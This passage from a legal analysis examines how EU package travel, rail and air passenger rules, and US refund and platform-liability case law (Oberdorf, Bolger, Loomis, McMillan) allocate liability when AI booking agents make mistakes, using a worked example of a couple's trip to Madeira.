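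The third-party defence is unlikely to protect an organiser whose own AI agent causes the failure. Suppose the agent, while watching for price drops during the trip, cancels the couple's room by mistake. The organiser could argue that the developer of the underlying model is a third party that provides no travel services. But the error was foreseeable, because published tests show how often such agents make mistakes, and the organiser could have avoided it by not letting the agent cancel rooms unsupervised.

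The contract can limit damages, but not to less than three times the price of the package, which is €7,200 for the Madeira trip. The limit does not apply to personal injury or to damage caused intentionally or negligently, so it mainly helps organisers that were not to blame. Where an international convention caps an airline's liability, the same cap applies to the organiser. Travellers can claim under both the Directive and the separate rules on passenger rights, but any payment under one reduces what they can get under the other. National law must give them at least two years to bring a claim.

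**A hotel closed by wildfire.** If the hotel in failure B closed because its owner overbooked it or ran out of money, the organiser has no defence. A wildfire is a harder case because the defences in Article 14 apply to damages, not to the duty to remedy the fault under Article 13. Article 13 excuses the organiser only if a remedy is impossible or disproportionately expensive. On that wording, the organiser must still house the couple after a fire, and reimburse the €2,000 if it doesn't. It could argue that €2,000 is disproportionate for a room that cost €1,400. If a court agreed, the couple would get a price reduction of €1,400 but could not recover the other €600, because the fire gives the organiser a defence to damages.

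### Cancellation and refunds

Travellers can end a package contract at any time before the package starts. If they change their minds, the organiser can charge a termination fee, which is either a reasonable standard amount set in the contract or the price minus the costs it saves and the money it makes by reselling the services. This helps even a couple who chose the wrong month themselves. A hotel that sells them a non-refundable room directly can usually keep the whole price. If they paid €2,400 for a package and the organiser recovers €1,000 from its suppliers, it can keep at most €1,400 under the second method.

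Travellers don't have to pay the fee if unavoidable and extraordinary circumstances at the destination will significantly affect the trip. If wildfires reach Funchal a week before departure, the couple can cancel and get all €2,400 back, but no additional compensation. If they had booked the services separately, an airline still flying to the island could have kept its €700.

The organiser must pay the refund within 14 days of the end of the contract. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, it must do so without waiting for the traveller to ask. It may offer a voucher instead, but must first tell the traveller clearly that they can refuse it. A voucher lasts for up to 12 months, and the parties can extend it once. When it expires, the organiser must automatically repay any unused part of the refund.

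The traveller has to accept a voucher expressly. If the couple tell a personal agent to "sort out the refund" and it clicks to accept a voucher, they could argue that they never agreed to it. The organiser would reply that the click came from their account. The amendment does not mention software that accepts on a traveller's behalf, so a cautious organiser would ask the couple directly.

### Security against insolvency

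These rights are worth little if the organiser has no money, so Article 17 requires it to hold security, such as insurance or a guarantee fund, to refund travellers' payments if it becomes insolvent. If the package includes the return journey, the security must also cover the cost of bringing home travellers who are already away and, if necessary, their rooms until they leave.

When a supplier rather than the organiser becomes insolvent, the organiser is still there to perform the contract. If the airline fails, the organiser has to find other flights or refund the trip, so the couple don't need the security.

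It used to be unclear whether insolvency cover included refunds owed to travellers who had cancelled before the organiser failed. In joined cases from Austria and Belgium (C-771/22 and C-45/23), travellers had cancelled because of exceptional circumstances and were waiting for refunds when the organiser became insolvent. The Court of Justice ruled in July 2024 that they could be reimbursed, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Justice has ruled that traveller can be reimbursed*. The 2026 amendment adds this rule to Article 17 and extends the cover to vouchers, up to the amount of the refund they replaced. It also requires that travellers receive their money within six months of sending the necessary documents, or nine in exceptional cases.

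Member states will also have to publish online lists of the organisers whose customers are protected. An AI agent could check such a list before paying, and a front-end company whose agent sent €2,400 to an unlisted organiser would struggle to show that it had taken care.

### When the booking itself is wrong

The duties described so far concern services that do not match the contract. In failure A, the mistake may be in the contract. If the organiser confirmed a hotel for May but reserved it for June, it has failed to perform the contract and must find a room for May. If the confirmation says June, the hotel will provide what the contract promises, so the couple need a rule that covers booking errors.

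Under Article 21 of the European Union's Package Travel Directive, a trader is liable for errors caused by technical defects in the booking system that are attributable to the trader. A trader that has agreed to arrange the booking of a package is also liable for "the errors made during the booking process". The 2015 text extends this second rule to linked travel arrangements, but the 2026 amendment drops that extension. Under both versions, the trader is not liable for errors that are attributable to the traveller or caused by unavoidable and extraordinary circumstances.

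Sarah Prager, in a chapter of the *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive*, gives the example of a family who get rooms on different floors because a fault in their travel agent's software stopped their request for connecting rooms from reaching the hotel. Before 2015, an English travel agent could argue that it had been acting for somebody else when the error occurred. Article 21 of the directive removes that argument, and the family need not prove carelessness. Prager tentatively reads the article as making a travel agent that has agreed to arrange a package liable even for errors in a supplier's system, leaving it to recover the loss from the supplier. She is tentative because courts had yet to apply the rule.

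The exception for extraordinary circumstances will hardly ever help a trader. The trader controls its booking system, and Prager expects that better testing could almost always have prevented a defect. Another chapter of the *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive* calls the exception pointless, since it is hard to imagine a case that fits. To avoid liability, a trader whose AI agent books the wrong month will therefore have to show that the traveller caused the error.

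#### An AI agent that misreads a request

If the couple asked for May and the agent booked June, the trader is liable because the error arose during the booking process. The rule on the booking process does not require a "technical defect", so it does not matter whether a language model that confuses two months has one.

If the couple typed June by mistake, they bear the loss. Prager gives the example of a traveller who wants the Queens Hotel in Sharm El Sheikh but absent-mindedly asks for the Kings Hotel. Prager considers this hardly a booking error, because the mistake came before the booking process and the agent booked what the traveller requested.

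An unclear request, such as "arriving 05/06", falls between the two. The trader can argue that the couple's wording caused the error. *Tuleka* gives this argument some force, because the Court held that a failure is "attributable to" a person if it results from that person's conduct, whether or not the person was at fault. That ruling concerned the defences in Article 14, but Article 21 uses the same words. On this reading, the couple could bear the loss for writing a date in their own country's usual format.

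The better view is that the trader is liable if its agent neither asked what the date meant nor showed the couple how it had interpreted it. Turning an everyday request into exact dates is part of arranging the booking, which is what the trader agreed to do. The couple's message made an error possible, but the agent booked the wrong month because it guessed. The exception should also be read narrowly, because the Court has stressed that the Directive makes organisers strictly liable and restricts their defences. Prager adds that the trader probably has to prove how and why the error occurred, so missing conversation logs would count against it.

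As under ordinary contract law, the couple bear the loss if they approved a page showing how the agent had interpreted their unclear request. If they clearly asked for May and then approved June, the exception fits less well, because the agent made the error and the couple only failed to notice it. A national court might still reduce the award because they could easily have avoided the loss. No court has yet ruled under Article 21 on an AI agent's misreading of a request.

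### Retailers and organisers outside Europe

A front-end company whose agent sells a tour operator's ready-made packages is a retailer. The Directive requires it to give customers information and pass on their messages, and Article 21 makes it liable for mistakes in bookings it agreed to arrange. It does not have to pay for a closed hotel unless national law makes it liable. Article 13 lets each member state make retailers responsible alongside organisers, and France has done so. The 2026 amendment keeps this choice, and the new standard information form has a space for naming the retailer where it is liable. The same chat service may therefore owe a French customer €2,000 in failure B but owe nothing to a customer in another country.

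Under Article 20, when an organiser is established outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), a retailer established in a member state takes on the organiser's duties on performance and insolvency, unless it provides evidence that the organiser complies with them. An Irish website that sells a British or American company's packages should therefore obtain proof of the organiser's insolvency cover before its agent offers them. Without that proof, it may have to replace the hotel and refund the money itself.

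This rule applies only if there is a retailer in the EU. If an American front-end company is the organiser and sells directly to travellers in Lisbon, there may be no European business to claim against. Portuguese law still requires the company to hold insolvency security if it directs its sales to Portugal, but the couple would have to claim against the American company for the closed hotel.

### The cost in Madeira, with and without a package

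The table uses the amounts already given for each failure. "Without a package" means separate contracts with each supplier and no linked travel arrangement.

| What goes wrong | With a package | Without a package |
|---|---|---|
| A: the agent books the hotel for the wrong month, and the couple lose €1,600 | The trader that arranged the booking owes €1,600, unless the error was the couple's | The hotel keeps €1,400, and the couple must prove carelessness to recover €1,600 from the front-end company |
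| B: the hotel is closed, and a replacement costs €2,000 | The organiser provides the replacement or reimburses €2,000 | The hotel owes a €1,400 refund, and the couple must claim the other €600 from it as damages |
| D: the business that took the whole payment fails before departure | The organiser's security refunds €2,400 | The couple join the other creditors with a claim for €2,400 |
| D: only the airline fails, holding €700 | The organiser replaces the flights or refunds €2,400 | The couple lose €700 unless another form of protection applies, and must buy new flights |

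In failure A, both couples may recover the same amount, but the package changes what they have to prove. The couple with a package must show what they asked for and what the agent booked. The couple without one must also show that the front-end company fell below a reasonable standard, and must answer any argument that they approved the June dates. If they fail on either point, they may lose the whole €1,600.

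In failure B the agent did nothing wrong, so without a package the front-end company owes nothing. The couple depend on a hotel in another country that has closed. Many people would accept the €1,400 refund and give up on the €600. If a wildfire closed the hotel, the couple may have no claim to the €600.

If an airline fails, a couple without a package can lose more than the €700 they paid for flights. If new flights cost €900, they will have spent €1,600 instead of €700, a loss of €900. If they cannot find any, the hotel and car-hire firm can still provide their services and may keep the other €1,700 on non-refundable rates, so the couple could lose the full €2,400. With a package, they have one contract price to reclaim, and the organiser has to deal with the unused room and car.

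## Bundles made only of tickets: missed connections and refunds

Flights, ferries and trains cannot form a package on their own, because package law requires two different types of service and these are all passenger transport. No organiser is responsible for the whole journey, so each carrier answers only for its own leg. In failure C, where a late flight to Lisbon made the couple miss their flight to Madeira, neither airline had promised them a connection.

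Carriers can make that promise by selling the whole journey under a single contract. Rail law calls this a through-ticket, and airlines sell connecting flights the same way. Cases are harder when someone else, such as an AI agent, combines separate tickets. EU law then gives train passengers a claim against the seller that air passengers lack. It has no specific rule for people who miss a flight because their train was late.

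### Rail tickets: the price back plus 75%

Article 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/782 on rail passengers' rights and obligations* (2021), which has applied since June 2023, treats railway companies and other sellers differently. Tickets that a railway company sells for a journey in "a single commercial transaction" count as a through-ticket. If a delay makes the passenger miss a connection, the company must offer a later train or a refund. A passenger who continues the journey can generally claim 25% of the price for arriving one to two hours late and 50% for longer delays.

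If a passenger misses a connection, a ticket vendor or tour operator that "has combined the tickets on its own initiative" must refund everything paid for the tickets in that transaction and pay an additional 75% of that amount, rather than provide a later train.

Suppose a rail booking site's AI agent sells a traveller a ticket from Amsterdam to Paris for €90 and another from Paris to Milan for €110, in one purchase. The first train is late and the traveller misses the second. Within 30 days of the request, the site owes €350, made up of a €200 refund for both tickets, including the train that did run, and €150 in compensation. The site doesn't have to get the traveller to Milan, and a last-minute seat and a night in Paris could cost more than €350. National law may let the traveller claim the difference. With a through-ticket, the railway would have had to get the traveller to Milan, and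 would also have owed €100 for an arrival two hours late.

The article does not specify what must have caused the missed connection, so its literal wording covers a passenger who missed the train by staying too long at lunch in Paris. The Regulation's definition of a "missed connection" requires an earlier train to have run late, left early or not run at all, but applies only to through-tickets. A court would probably require one of those causes here too.

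The seller avoids liability if it told the passenger before the purchase that the tickets were separate contracts, and also stated this on the tickets or in some other form the passenger can keep. It has to prove that it did both. An AI agent that mentions the point in a chat meets only the first of the article's requirements if the message disappears when the session ends, but a line on the confirmation would meet the second. No clause in the seller's terms can remove the liability.

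A seller can therefore avoid a €350 bill with one sentence, much as a seller can avoid becoming an organiser under Article 5a of the amended Package Travel Directive. ALLRAIL, the trade association for newer railway companies, dislikes the sentence for a different reason. Its *The Great Rail Ticket Unbundling Part II* (2026) compares it to a booking that carries a "DO NOT TAKE THE TRAIN" warning. According to *Advancing EU rail passenger rights*, a study by the campaign group Transport & Environment, passengers have no guaranteed rights on 40% of the rail journeys that could replace Europe's 30 most flown cross-border routes.

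Some railways let passengers with separate tickets board the next train free under a voluntary scheme called the Agreement on Journey Continuation. Few passengers know about it. An AI agent still in contact with a stranded traveller could help by mentioning it before selling a new ticket.

### Whose initiative it was

A traveller types "Amsterdam to Milan on Friday, by train", and the agent picks two trains that leave 40 minutes to cross Paris from one station to another. The seller may argue that it combined the tickets at the traveller's request, not "on its own initiative". The Regulation does not define that phrase, and no court has applied it to an AI agent.

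If naming a destination were enough to shift the initiative to the traveller, as the seller argues, the rule would hardly ever apply, because every ticket sale begins with a passenger who wants to go somewhere. The article is about who combined the tickets, and the traveller in this example chose neither train. The European Commission used the same phrase in its proposal on journeys that mix modes of transport, where it contrasted intermediaries that bundle tickets "on their own initiative" with passengers who buy separate tickets. An agent that is given a destination and chooses the trains is plainly doing the bundling.

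The result probably doesn't change if the agent offers three itineraries and the traveller picks one, because the seller put all three together. If the traveller names both trains and the agent only buys them, the result is different because the traveller took the initiative. The same is true if the traveller rejects the agent's longer connection and insists on the 40-minute one, which the conversation log should show.

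Front-end companies that sell no travel may have a better defence in the definition of a ticket vendor, which requires "a contract or other arrangement" with a railway company. A booking site has one, but a personal agent that logs in to the traveller's own railway accounts probably doesn't, in which case the 75% rule does not apply to the company behind it. If that agent buys both tickets from one railway in a single purchase, the railway is responsible for the connection. If it buys them on two railways' websites, nobody is responsible, even though the traveller arranged both tickets in one conversation.

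### Flights on separate tickets

Travel sellers call a journey like the couple's a self-transfer. The passengers collect their bags in Lisbon, check in again and go back through security, and the second airline does not treat them as connecting passengers. These itineraries are often cheaper than a connecting flight and sometimes the only way to reach a place on a given day, so an agent that searches for the lowest fare will find many.

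Under current EU rules, an airline owes €250 to €600, depending on distance, to each passenger who reaches their final destination at least three hours late, unless it proves extraordinary circumstances. When one contract covers both flights, the final destination is Madeira. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Folkerts* (C-11/11, 2013) that a short delay to the first flight can therefore lead to compensation if it causes a long delay at the final destination. With separate tickets, the final destination of the first flight is Lisbon.

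Some online agencies offer their own guarantee against missed connections, either included in the price or sold as an extra. The best-known example is Kiwi.com, a Czech agency that combines flights from airlines that do not cooperate. If a delay breaks the connection, the agency typically finds another flight or refunds the unused one. Such guarantees usually require the traveller to contact the agency quickly and accept its alternative, so a couple who buy new seats at the airport desk may lose their claim. They normally exclude passengers who reach the airport late or lack a transit visa, and some limit the amount or pay in credit.

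A guarantee also depends on the agency's finances, because the insolvency security for packages doesn't cover a bundle made only of flights. The guarantee applies only to flights bought in the agency's own booking, so a traveller whose personal agent buys directly from two airlines doesn't have one.

### The late flight to Lisbon

Suppose new seats from Lisbon to Madeira cost €360 and the couple spend €120 on a room for the night. They have spent an extra €480, and a €200 hotel night in Madeira goes unused, so they lose €680 in total.

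If a single contract covered both flights, the airline would have to carry the couple to Madeira and look after them while they waited, and compensation would depend on when they arrived there. With separate tickets, and a first flight of no more than 1,500 kilometres, they get €500 between them if they landed in Lisbon three hours late, but nothing under the same rules if they landed two hours and 50 minutes late.

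They can also try a claim under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel, which makes an airline liable for damage caused by delay unless it took all reasonable measures to avoid the damage. The first airline would object that it did not know about the onward ticket. They cannot collect twice for the same loss.

**The agent's choice of flights.** Whether the front-end company owes anything depends largely on how much time the agent left between the flights. An agent that allowed 55 minutes to collect bags, check in and clear security, and did not mention that the tickets were separate, did less than a careful human travel agent would. If it allowed five hours and the plane was six hours late, carelessness is much harder to show. AI agents are known to leave too little time, and even the best one in the TREK test sometimes did.

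The hotel can change the result. If the couple bought the flights and the hotel as a package, the organiser sold them transport to Madeira and has to get them there. It bears the €480 and owes a price reduction of about €200 for the lost night. It cannot blame the delay on an outsider, because the late airline is one of its suppliers.

If the ticket between Lisbon and Madeira is a return, the passenger may also lose the flight home, because many airlines cancel it when a passenger misses the flight out. The European Union's *Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2026) ends this practice for flights under the same contract. It also makes reasonable corrections to a misspelt name free, which will help when an agent mistypes a passenger's name but not in failure A, because a name correction cannot change the date.

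### What the EU has enacted and what it has only proposed

| Measure | Status | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Revised air passenger rights, Regulation (EU) 2026/2202 | Law since 22 October 2026 | Mostly from 23 October 2027 |
| Refunds through intermediaries | Approved by the European Parliament on 20 October 2026 | From the date set in the published text |
| Single rail tickets | Commission proposal of May 2026 | Not law |
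| Journeys that mix modes of transport | Commission proposal of 2023, still under negotiation in October 2026 | Not law |

The dates for the air regulation come from *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026), a guide by SkyRefund, a company that pursues passengers' claims. Before passengers buy, the airline or, where appropriate, the intermediary will have to tell them clearly whether one contract covers their whole trip. The couple in failure C would then know that nobody had promised them the connection, but they would not gain a right to another flight.

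BEUC, the European consumer organisation, welcomed the deal's end to no-show clauses in *EU lawmakers agree to improve air passenger rights* (2026). But Leal (2026) reported in *Inside the EU's bittersweet deal to update air passenger rights* that consumer groups thought the deal fell short and airline associations thought nobody had won. The European Passengers' Federation (EPF) had wanted broader cover for missed connections and mixed journeys, according to its *APR 2025 trilogue recommendations* (2026).

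#### Refunds that pass through an agency

When an airline cancels a flight, the refund may have to come through the intermediary that sold the ticket. Airlines and passengers have litigated up to the Court of Justice over whether the refund includes the intermediary's commission. Under the new rules, as described in The Brussels Times' *Airlines face tougher refund rules as EU Parliament backs sweeping travel reforms* (2026), the passenger gets everything back within 14 days, including the intermediary's fee. The airline has seven days to pay the intermediary, which then has seven days to pay the passenger. If the couple paid €700 for flights and a €30 booking fee, they should receive €730. The intermediary must also explain the refund process at booking.

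Travel agents object to the €30. Their European association, ECTAA, argues that an agency has already done its work when the airline cancels, and its president called the rule "fundamentally unfair" (Corry, 2026, *ECTAA Raises Concerns over passenger rights agreement*). The objection has some force when a person spent an afternoon on a complicated itinerary, but less when software did the work in seconds. The rule, however, exempts only micro-enterprises, which in EU law normally have fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets. A new AI company could therefore be exempt while an ordinary high-street agency is not.

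The two seven-day periods are also designed for a short chain of companies. If Vayo buys an airline ticket through Expedia, the refund may have to pass through both businesses before it reaches the couple. A single 14-day limit would serve the couple better, however many companies handle the money.

#### One rail ticket, several railways

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/782* (2026) would replace most of Article 12. Tickets for one rail journey bought in a single commercial transaction would become a "single ticket", whoever sold them. The railway whose delay caused the missed connection would be responsible for the rest of the journey, and the next railway would have to take the passenger on its next train if it had seats. A warning that the contracts were separate would no longer remove this protection. A seller able to sell the journey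 in one purchase could not split it into several.

The phrase "own initiative" would also be removed. A ticket vendor would be liable only if it sold a connection shorter than the official minimum and the passenger missed it. It would owe 75% of the price, plus either a refund or the reasonable cost of another route, whichever the passenger chose. In the Milan example, if the traveller paid €260 for a new seat, the site would owe that amount plus €150, a total of €410. This rule would suit AI agents because ordinary code can compare a connection with a published minimum, whereas nobody can be certain how a court would read "initiative".

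The Commission estimates the benefit to passengers at €7.78 billion between 2028 and 2050, and the cost to railways at €2.14 billion. Railway companies warn that fares will rise, and the large established ones prefer voluntary schemes. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of national consumer organisations, supports the proposal as closing "a real and long-standing gap". The German travel association DRV wants sellers to be liable only if the railways supply complete, correct and current connection data, according to tip's *DRV begrüßt EU Passenger Package* (2026). That condition is fair for a seller that uses the railways' data, but it would be a poor excuse for an agent that took its times from an outdated web page.

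#### A train to the airport

None of this covers a traveller whose late train makes them miss a flight. The Commission estimated that 91 million passengers combined modes of transport in 2019, most of them on tickets they had bought separately. Its 2023 proposal deals with passengers who have one contract for the whole journey, those whose tickets were bundled by an intermediary, and those who bought each ticket themselves. For bundled tickets, it would impose liability much like that under the present rail rule, and a clear warning would again avoid it. A working draft by the Council of the EU (2024) limited the law to journeys on which EU passenger rights already apply to every leg, so a taxi or hire car would fall outside it.

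The sellers' main complaint is again about fees. DRV argued in October that a booking service does not become worthless because a train or flight does not run, according to tip's *Fahrgastrechte* (2026). It rejects a general duty to repay. Until the lawmakers agree, a couple whose agent left 30 minutes between a train and a flight can sue only for carelessness.

### Refunds in the United States

US federal law has no counterpart to the 75% rule, and in 2025 the Transportation Department dropped a plan to make airlines compensate passengers for delays. Federal law protects air passengers mainly through refunds. Under the Department's April 2024 rule, passengers automatically get their money back if the airline cancels or significantly changes their flight and they do not accept an alternative. A change is significant if, for example, it delays arrival by three hours on a domestic flight or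 six on an international one. Congress wrote those limits into law the same year. Refunds to a credit card are due within seven business days.

The merchant of record owes the refund. If an online agency's name is on the card statement, the agency must pay, even when it has already passed the money to the airline. If the airline took the payment, the airline must pay. An agency that owes a refund may keep a service fee it disclosed at the time of booking, unlike an EU intermediary under the new rules.

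Federal law defines a ticket agent broadly enough to include a business that offers to arrange flights without operating any, so a front-end company could well be one. But it would owe a refund only if it took the payment. Google avoids this duty by sending travellers to the airline or a booking platform to buy their flights. An assistant that charged €700 for flights in its own name would have the duty, and the traveller could also dispute the charge with the card issuer.

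Officials announced in September 2025 that they would revisit parts of the refund rules, including what counts as a cancelled flight. Anyone handling a new claim should check the current text before relying on the 2024 version.

Under the American rules, the couple in failure C would get nothing from the Madeira airline, whose flight left on time, and no refund for the late flight to Lisbon, which they took. The rules are more useful when an AI agent books the wrong month. Airlines must let customers either hold a fare for 24 hours or cancel without charge within 24 hours of booking, provided they book at least a week before departure. This requirement does not apply to ticket agents, so a traveller who notices the mistake the same evening may be able to cancel without charge if the AI agent bought from the airline, but not if it bought from an online agency.

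## Whether a platform answers for the sellers on it

If neither package law nor a ticket rule applies, a traveller can still argue that the front-end company is like an online marketplace and should answer for the businesses it deals with. American travellers need this argument most, because the United States has no general statute on package travel. If a couple there buy flights and a hotel in one chat and the hotel is closed, they have no organiser to claim against.

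### What state travel laws protect

Several states regulate "sellers of travel". California's definition includes businesses that arrange air or sea travel, or advertise that they can, so it could cover a front-end company that runs no flights or hotels. According to the California Attorney General's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a seller of travel must register with the state and, before taking any payment, tell the customer in writing the itinerary, the total price and the cancellation policy. Registration is not a licence, because the office issues a number to any applicant that supplies the required information.

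Most of the other rules protect money paid in advance. A seller may not spend one passenger's payment on another passenger's trip or on its own rent. Some sellers must also hold a bond or a trust account. The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 17550.15* (2011) requires sellers with a trust account to deposit everything they receive from customers into it. The California Legislature's *AB 2106* (2016) describes a restitution fund that compensates people whom a seller of travel has failed to refund. Only businesses located in California can join, so the fund does not help customers of companies based elsewhere.

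These rules suit failure D, in which a company fails while holding the couple's €2,400. They do little in failure B, because the €1,400 has already reached the hotel and no trust account covers the extra €600 that a replacement costs. If a personal agent pays suppliers directly with the traveller's own card, the front-end company holds no money for the law to protect.

### Who counts as the seller

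US courts have worked out the liability of platforms mostly in cases against Amazon. More than a million other businesses sell through its website, and people injured by their products often sue Amazon because they cannot find the seller. The claims rely on strict liability, under which a business that sells a defective product pays for the injuries the product causes, even if the business was careful. This liability applies to shops as well as manufacturers. The dispute is over whether Amazon should be treated as a shop for goods it never owned.

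Heather Oberdorf bought a dog collar on Amazon in December 2014 from a seller called The Furry Gang, which posted it to her from Nevada. The next month a ring on the collar broke, and the lead sprang back into her face and left her permanently blind in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find The Furry Gang. A federal appeals court decided her claim in the Third Circuit's *Oberdorf v. Amazon.com Inc* (2019), using four questions that Pennsylvania's highest court had asked when it excused an auction house from liability for a tractor:

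- Is the defendant the only business in the chain that the injured person can reach?
- Would liability give it a reason to promote safety?
- Is it better placed than the customer to keep defective products out of circulation?
- Can it spread the cost of compensation through its charges?

Two of the three judges answered yes to all four. Sellers could contact customers only through Amazon, which did not check whether anyone could sue those sellers. Amazon could remove any listing, and it could charge riskier sellers more. Judge Scirica dissented. He thought a seller is almost always someone who transfers ownership, and that Amazon, like the auctioneer, only assisted a sale between two other people.

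On 23 August 2019, about seven weeks after issuing the *Oberdorf* decision, the Third Circuit vacated it to rehear the case, according to the law review article *The Cost of Business*. In June 2020 the full court asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court to answer the question because it was "unable to predict" how that court would rule, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Amazon's products liability case heads to Penn. Supreme Court* (2020). The parties settled before the state court answered, so *Oberdorf* is useful for its reasoning but is not binding.

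In California the same argument succeeded and the ruling survived. Angela Bolger paid $12.30 for a laptop battery from "E-Life", the trading name of a Hong Kong company. Amazon kept the battery in its own warehouse, shipped it in an Amazon box and took $4.87 in fees. The battery exploded, and Bolger spent two weeks in hospital with burns. The California Court of Appeal's *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020) held that Amazon was strictly liable if the battery was defective, whether it was called a retailer, a distributor or a facilitator. Amazon objected that it had not chosen to offer this battery, but the judges replied that it had chosen to host the listing, take the order and the payment, and keep the seller away from the customer, all for its own commercial purposes.

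In *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC* (2021), the seller's side shipped a hoverboard directly to Kisha Loomis, so it never passed through Amazon's hands as Bolger's battery had. It caught fire while charging in her bedroom, and she burned her hand and foot. A different division of the California Court of Appeal held that Amazon could be liable without having possessed the product. Amazon had dealt with the customer, taken the order, passed it to the seller, collected the money and kept a percentage ($55.50 of the $370 price), and the judges considered these five acts typical of a retailer. Amazon compared itself to the owner of a shopping mall, but mall owners do not handle the payments and messages for every sale.

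Under a second test in *Loomis*, a business outside the usual chain from factory to shop can be strictly liable if it profited directly from the sale, its part was necessary to bring the product to market, and it could substantially influence how the product was made or distributed. The judges found enough evidence on each point to send the case back to the trial court.

Texas chose a much simpler test. In *Amazon.com, Incorporated v. Morgan McMillan* (2021), the Texas Supreme Court held by five judges to two that in an ordinary sale only a business that gives up legal ownership (title) can be a seller. A 19-month-old girl had swallowed a battery from a remote control that her father bought on Amazon, and the leaking fluid permanently damaged her oesophagus. The seller had an address in China and never answered the lawsuit. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote control and handled all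 customer service, but the majority grouped it with auctioneers, newspapers and delivery firms, which help other people sell. Under this test, a front-end company avoids liability as a seller unless it buys rooms wholesale and resells them, as some travel companies do.

### A regulator's view, and the states still undecided

In July 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US agency responsible for recalls, decided unanimously that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hairdryers and children's pyjamas that other businesses had sold through its warehouses. This made Amazon legally responsible for recalling them. Amazon had argued that it was only an intermediary and logistics provider, similar to a delivery service, according to Consumer Reports' *Amazon refuses to take legal responsibility for consumer safety*. The article also quotes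 the Commission's answer that Amazon had "extensive control" over these products, including pricing, payment, packaging, delivery, customer service and refunds.

Amazon sued in March 2025, after the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued a second order that January. On 24 November 2026 a federal court in Maryland granted judgment to the Commission and dismissed the challenge, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026). Amazon can appeal, since this was a trial court's ruling. The ruling concerns a duty to the government to recall and remedy products, not a duty to pay damages to an injured customer.

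Minnesota may be next to rule on damages. A battery that Amazon had stored and shipped for another seller caught fire and did $3.8 million of damage to an office, according to Legal Newsline. A federal judge predicted that the state's courts would not hold Amazon strictly liable, but on 27 April 2026 the Eighth Circuit (2026) declined to rely on a prediction and put the question to the Minnesota Supreme Court.

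Washington's highest court took a different approach on 19 February 2026, when it allowed the families of teenagers who had died by suicide to sue Amazon for negligence over a toxic substance bought on its site. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fails to Stop Reinstated Teen Suicide Substance Claims* (2026) reported the court's view that Amazon had a duty of reasonable care in selling it. A plaintiff suing for negligence must prove that Amazon was careless, but not that it owned the goods.

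The lawyers Etemad and Kilger (2026), in *Platform Liability Is Expanding*, see a clear trend towards letting claims against platforms proceed. They are right about California and about negligence claims in Washington, but they overstate the trend for strict liability elsewhere. Texas has rejected strict liability for platforms, and the Pennsylvania and Minnesota courts have not decided whether to allow it.

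### Payment, price, delivery and contact

Outside Texas, the courts and the Commission asked how much of the sale Amazon controlled. No single fact was decisive. Delivery mattered in *Bolger* and to the Commission but not in *Loomis*. Sellers set their own prices on Amazon, but its contract barred them from charging less elsewhere, and the *Oberdorf* majority counted that restriction as control. Every decision against Amazon cited payment and contact with the buyer.

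The table compares Amazon with the three ways of offering an AI agent. Individual products vary, so the entries are typical positions.

| | Amazon's marketplace | A travel seller's own assistant | A general assistant that books hotels, such as Google's AI Mode | A personal agent, such as one of OpenAI's Dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Amazon collects it and can withhold it from the seller | The travel company often collects it | The hotel or booking platform collects it | The supplier collects it through the traveller's account |
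| Price | The seller sets it, within Amazon's rules | The supplier usually sets it, and the travel company may add fees or discounts | The hotel or booking platform sets it | The supplier sets it |
| Delivery | Amazon ships some of the goods | The supplier performs the service | The hotel performs the service | The supplier performs the service |
| Contact | All messages pass through Amazon | The travel company handles much of it | The hotel or booking platform handles customer service | The supplier can write to the traveller directly |
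| Choice | The customer picks from listings | The agent suggests, and the traveller approves | The agent suggests, and the traveller approves | The agent may choose alone |

A travel company that takes bookings through its own assistant performs all five acts in *Loomis*. A general assistant that leaves payment and service to the hotel performs two or three. A personal agent usually only takes the traveller's instruction and places the order.

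AI agents go further than Amazon did on the point in the last row. Amazon's best argument in *Bolger* was that it had not selected the battery. An agent told to find a hotel selects one, and the traveller may never see the alternatives. A court that cares about influence over the purchase could give that influence more weight than the handling of money.

### From exploding batteries to a closed hotel

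No court has applied the Amazon cases to a booking made by an AI agent, and Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity raises a different question. The analogy therefore depends on the reasons the courts gave in the Amazon cases, some of which fit travel well.

The reasons California's courts gave for making Amazon share the cost also apply to online travel agencies. A traveller may be no more able to sue a closed hotel on an Atlantic island than Bolger was to sue a battery seller in Hong Kong. An agency deals with the same hotels year after year, so it can drop those that turn guests away and use its commissions to recover what it pays out.

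The reasons for holding a platform responsible for its sellers apply poorly to a personal agent. The court in *Bolger* distinguished Amazon from auctioneers, who have a "random and accidental" role in a sale and no continuing relationship through which to influence safety. An agent that logs in to a hotel's website once, for one traveller, has about as little influence over the hotel as an auctioneer has over the manufacturer of a tractor it sells.

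The larger difficulty is that strict product liability in California covers physical harm to people and property. It does not cover purely economic loss, such as the cost of replacing the defective product, as the California Court of Appeal noted in *Bolger*. The couple who pay €2,000 for a replacement room have lost only money. Bolger could not have used this doctrine to recover the $12.30 if the battery had only failed to charge.

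A hotel stay is also a service, and California's Supreme Court held in *Peterson v. Superior Court* (1995) that a hotel is not strictly liable when a defect in the building injures a guest. It would be strange to apply a stricter rule to the company that booked the room than to the hotel. The *Oberdorf* majority limited its decision to physical products and expressed no view on other online marketplaces.

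The hire car in the Madeira bundle is different because a car is a product. Since 1970, California has applied strict liability to businesses that rent out goods. Suppose an online travel agency's assistant takes the order, charges the €300 and keeps a commission, and the brakes fail because of a defect in the car. If California law governed the claim, the injured driver could cite *Loomis* to argue that the agency is liable for the defect. The argument would fail in Texas because the agency never held title to the car. If the hire firm had no car available on the day, neither state's product liability law would help the customer.

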